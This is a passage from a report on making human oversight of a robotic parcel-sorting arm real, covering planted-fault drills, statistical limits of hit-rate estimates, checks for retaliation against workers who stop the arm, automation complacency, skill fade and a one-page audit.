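Some planted faults should occur while the screen shows high confidence. Nine of the depot's 20 natural faults occur at 99% confidence, so about 18 of 40 planted faults should too. Wrong labels work well here because they don't lower the arm's confidence figure. The mix should also include faults that don't make the arm stop or struggle, since novices in the study by Jiang and colleagues relied on obvious signs like these to notice faults.

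Results for confident errors need to be reported separately. If workers stop 20 of the 22 doubtful faults and 10 of the 18 confident ones, the hit rate is 75% overall, but 91% for doubtful faults and 56% for confident ones. In AI Frontiers, the researchers who ran the nurse experiment similarly recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails.

The depot should spread the planted faults evenly over day and night shifts, early and late hours, and permanent and agency staff. It should also plant only a few in each shift. Adding two faults per shift over 20 shifts would raise the total from 20 to 22 a shift, which hardly anyone would notice. Planting all 40 in one shift would triple the fault rate and test how well people perform when faults are common.

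In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with known targets and feedback to 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with hardly any false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making Ts seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

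Frequent planting could therefore improve attention as well as measure it. But in Becker and colleagues' experiments, the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. If a depot plants only wrong labels, its workers may check labels carefully and still miss sagging bags.

### What to do about misses

Workers should know that drills will take place, but not when. After each planted fault, the screen should show that it was a test, whether or not the worker stopped the arm. Time lost to drills should not reduce anyone's bonus. The depot should store results by shift and contract type, without names.

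Becker and colleagues report that airport screeners must attend remedial training if their monthly results fall below a set standard. At the depot, each worker would meet too few planted faults for their results to justify this. A worker who stops three of five planted faults could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from 23% to 88%.

It is more useful to ask workers anonymously why they didn't stop the robot when a fault occurred. Suppose they didn't stop it for 10 of 40 faults, and they say they didn't notice four, noticed two too late, and noticed four in time but didn't act. They then noticed 36 of the 40 faults (90%), had time to stop the robot for 34 of those 36 (94%), and stopped it for 30 of those 34 (88%). These are the three factors from the start of this report, and they multiply to 75%. Some workers will say they didn't notice a fault when in fact they were afraid to stop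 the robot, so the last factor is probably lower than 88%.

Even an unannounced drill flatters the arrangement a little, because a worker who suspects a test has an extra reason to press the button.

### How much 40 faults can tell

If workers stop 30 of 40 planted faults, the measured hit rate is 75%, but another 40 faults would probably give a different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible true rates:

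$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.75$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 86%. Because this interval includes 80%, a manager who had promised 80% can't tell from this evidence whether they kept that promise.

Suppose workers stop 34 of 40 planted faults the following year. The hit rate has risen from 75% to 85%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one comparison in four. To estimate a rate near 75% to within 5 percentage points, the depot would need roughly 290 planted faults, or about 145 shifts at two per shift. Several sites with the same arm could reach that number sooner by pooling their results.

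The formula also treats every fault as independent. If eight workers meet five faults each, and some workers are much better than others, the 40 results are not independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same worker, they give about as much information as 22 independent faults, and the range widens to 54% to 88%.

Comparisons between groups are the least certain results, because each group has fewer tests. If agency staff stop 6 of 10 faults and permanent staff stop 24 of 30, the true rate for agency staff could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The manager should treat the gap as a reason to plant more faults on agency shifts and to ask agency workers what happens when they stop the arm.

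### Checking for retaliation

To test whether workers are protected, an employer has to look at what happened to people who stopped the system, because it can't punish someone as a test. An auditor compares their pay, shifts, ratings and departures over the six months after each stop with those of colleagues who didn't stop the system. For agency staff, a departure includes the agency no longer sending them. The two groups should have similar jobs, contracts and lengths of service, because new workers may both stop the system more often and get worse shifts.

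The auditor needs names to make this comparison, but the manager doesn't need to see them. Someone outside the management chain should match the stop log with the staff records and report only group totals. This would also comply with the limits some lawmakers have proposed on sharing override data.

Suppose 6 of 30 workers who stopped the arm were later moved to night shifts, compared with 6 of 60 workers who never stopped it. The rate is twice as high, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The auditor should read the files of the six who were moved after stopping the arm, because a move two days after a stop, with no reason on record, is more informative than the percentages.

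Finding no cases of retaliation in a few dozen stops is only weak evidence that retaliation is rare. If the employer retaliated after 10% of stops, there would still be about a 4% chance of finding no cases in 30 stops ($0.9^{30}$). No recorded retaliation in 30 stops is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 stops without a case. Even then, the records would not include sighs, cold treatment or jobs given to someone else.

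This comparison also leaves out the workers who are most afraid, because they never stop the arm. The employer has to ask everyone, including people who have left, whether in the past month they let something continue that they thought should be stopped, and why.

On a small line, workers may not believe that such a survey is anonymous. To protect them, each person can toss a coin in private before answering. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and the rest answer honestly, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person held back. If 60 of 100 workers answer "yes", about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 10 come from the 50 or so who answered honestly, which suggests that about 20% held back. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1% to 39%.

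### Why attention declines

A good result in the first month may not last, because workers get used to a reliable arm. As automation increases, people react less well to failures, which *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) calls the lumberjack analogy.

The closest test with a robot is a laboratory study of quality control. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards for about 90 minutes. Half worked alone. The others received pictures that a robot arm appeared to have already inspected and marked, though the researchers had staged the inspection. Every defect was marked for the first three-quarters of the session, but five later defects were not. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

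Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, spent about the same time on it and thought they had done well. The students who worked after the robot seem to have looked without taking in what they saw, so a supervisor at the depot couldn't detect the problem by checking whether workers face the arm. The difference in performance was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.029), and the students had unlimited time to inspect still pictures. A worker with three seconds per pick could do worse, but a moving arm may hold attention better than a picture of a circuit board.

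In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 CVs each for mathematical ability, and told those with AI help how accurate it was. Recruiters followed the AI on 74% of CVs when it was 85% accurate, and on 53% when it was 75% accurate. Those with the less accurate AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each CV than recruiters without AI, who needed 20 seconds.

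HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed the others. The paper's figures only partly support this. The weaker AI's advantage was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06) on a ten-point scale that took confidence into account, and there was no reliable difference (p of about 0.5) on simple right or wrong answers. Recruiters with the better AI were right about 74% of the time, less often than the AI itself, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

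The finding about time and effort probably carries over to robots, at least in direction. The finding about accuracy is too weak to guide a purchase. The session lasted about an hour, and the AI's effect on accuracy didn't change between the two halves, so the experiment can't show a decline over months. The sorting arm is also right 98% of the time, far more often than either imperfect AI in the experiment.

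Buying a cheaper, less reliable arm to keep workers alert would make little sense. By the earlier estimate, workers stop 8 of 20 faults a shift and 12 get through. If the cheaper arm made 40 faults a shift, workers would have to stop 28 of them, or 70%, to keep the number that get through at 12. Planted faults can make errors seem more common without adding real ones.

However, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) suggests that people may correct a highly competent robot sooner because they expect more of it, while giving a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Participants also missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second. Attention may therefore improve while people learn how a robot behaves and decline only later, and short experiments can't detect that decline.

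One drill a year is unlikely to counter such a decline. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects, then bet either that its next attempt would succeed or on a coin toss. Failures made them trust the robot less, but they considered it reliable again once it succeeded. At the depot, the next success usually comes 29 seconds later. Watching a video is different from working beside a robot arm, but a few planted faults every week are probably better than 40 in January.

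### Whether manual skill fades

Workers also need to be able to sort by hand when the arm is out of service. The best-known recent evidence that AI erodes skill comes from bowel examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, where 19 experienced doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

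*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why other researchers dispute this result. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Given the statistical uncertainty, the later rate could have been as low as about 23%, so the trial only narrowly rules out a decline as large as the Polish one. The trial also used a different measure from the Polish study. The AI had not improved the experienced doctors'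 results, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

People who use an AI assistant may lose the willingness to try before they lose skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people, in which those who lost an AI assistant after using it for 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often. In the fractions task, they solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, so the participants had probably got used to not trying.

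These studies cover medical images and school exercises, and none shows how quickly a parcel sorter gets out of practice. Reading a label is easy to relearn. The skills of recognising a failing grip and guiding the arm by hand with a heavy box are probably easier to lose, and new workers may never have learned them. A depot can have everyone sort by hand for an hour each month and repeat the takeover test twice a year to find out whether workers are keeping these skills. If the results get worse, the practice sessions need to be longer or more frequent.

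### A one-page audit

An inspector can check the whole arrangement in this order:

| What to check | Evidence to see | Sign that it exists on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The arm halts when a worker presses the button from their usual position, and its measured stopping distance covers the heaviest load | Nobody has pressed the button since installation, or the supplier tested only an empty arm |
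| Signal | Stated confidence and observed success by parcel type since the last model update, and planted-fault results for confident errors | The supplier offers one average figure, and workers can't say what "95%" refers to |
| Authority | Night and agency workers can say who may stop, take over and restart, and the log contains stops from their shifts | Only managers can explain the policy, or workers ring a manager before pressing the button |
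| Protection | The comparison of workers who stopped the arm with those who didn't, the anonymous survey, and bonuses paid after false stops | There are no complaints and hardly any stops, or a ranking of staff by stops hangs in the office |
| Response | Arrival times for every call, including abandoned ones, and a few stops traced from the button to a repair and an answer to the worker | Nearly every record reads "no fault found, reset", while the same fault keeps coming back |

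The order matters because a failure early in the list makes later evidence hard to interpret. For instance, if the stop button is four metres away, workers may rarely press it because of the distance rather than fear.

Authority is the easiest item to fake. ICO's *meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment system in which software marks weak candidates red and a manager clicks to approve their rejection. The regulator treats those decisions as fully automated. The equivalent at a depot is a worker having to tap "confirm" before each pick. If the typical tap comes half a second after the prompt, 1,000 times a shift, the worker isn't checking anything, and the inspector should not count the taps as evidence of oversight.

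The inspector should choose which stops to trace and should speak to workers without a manager in the room. The employer should repeat the whole audit at least once a year.
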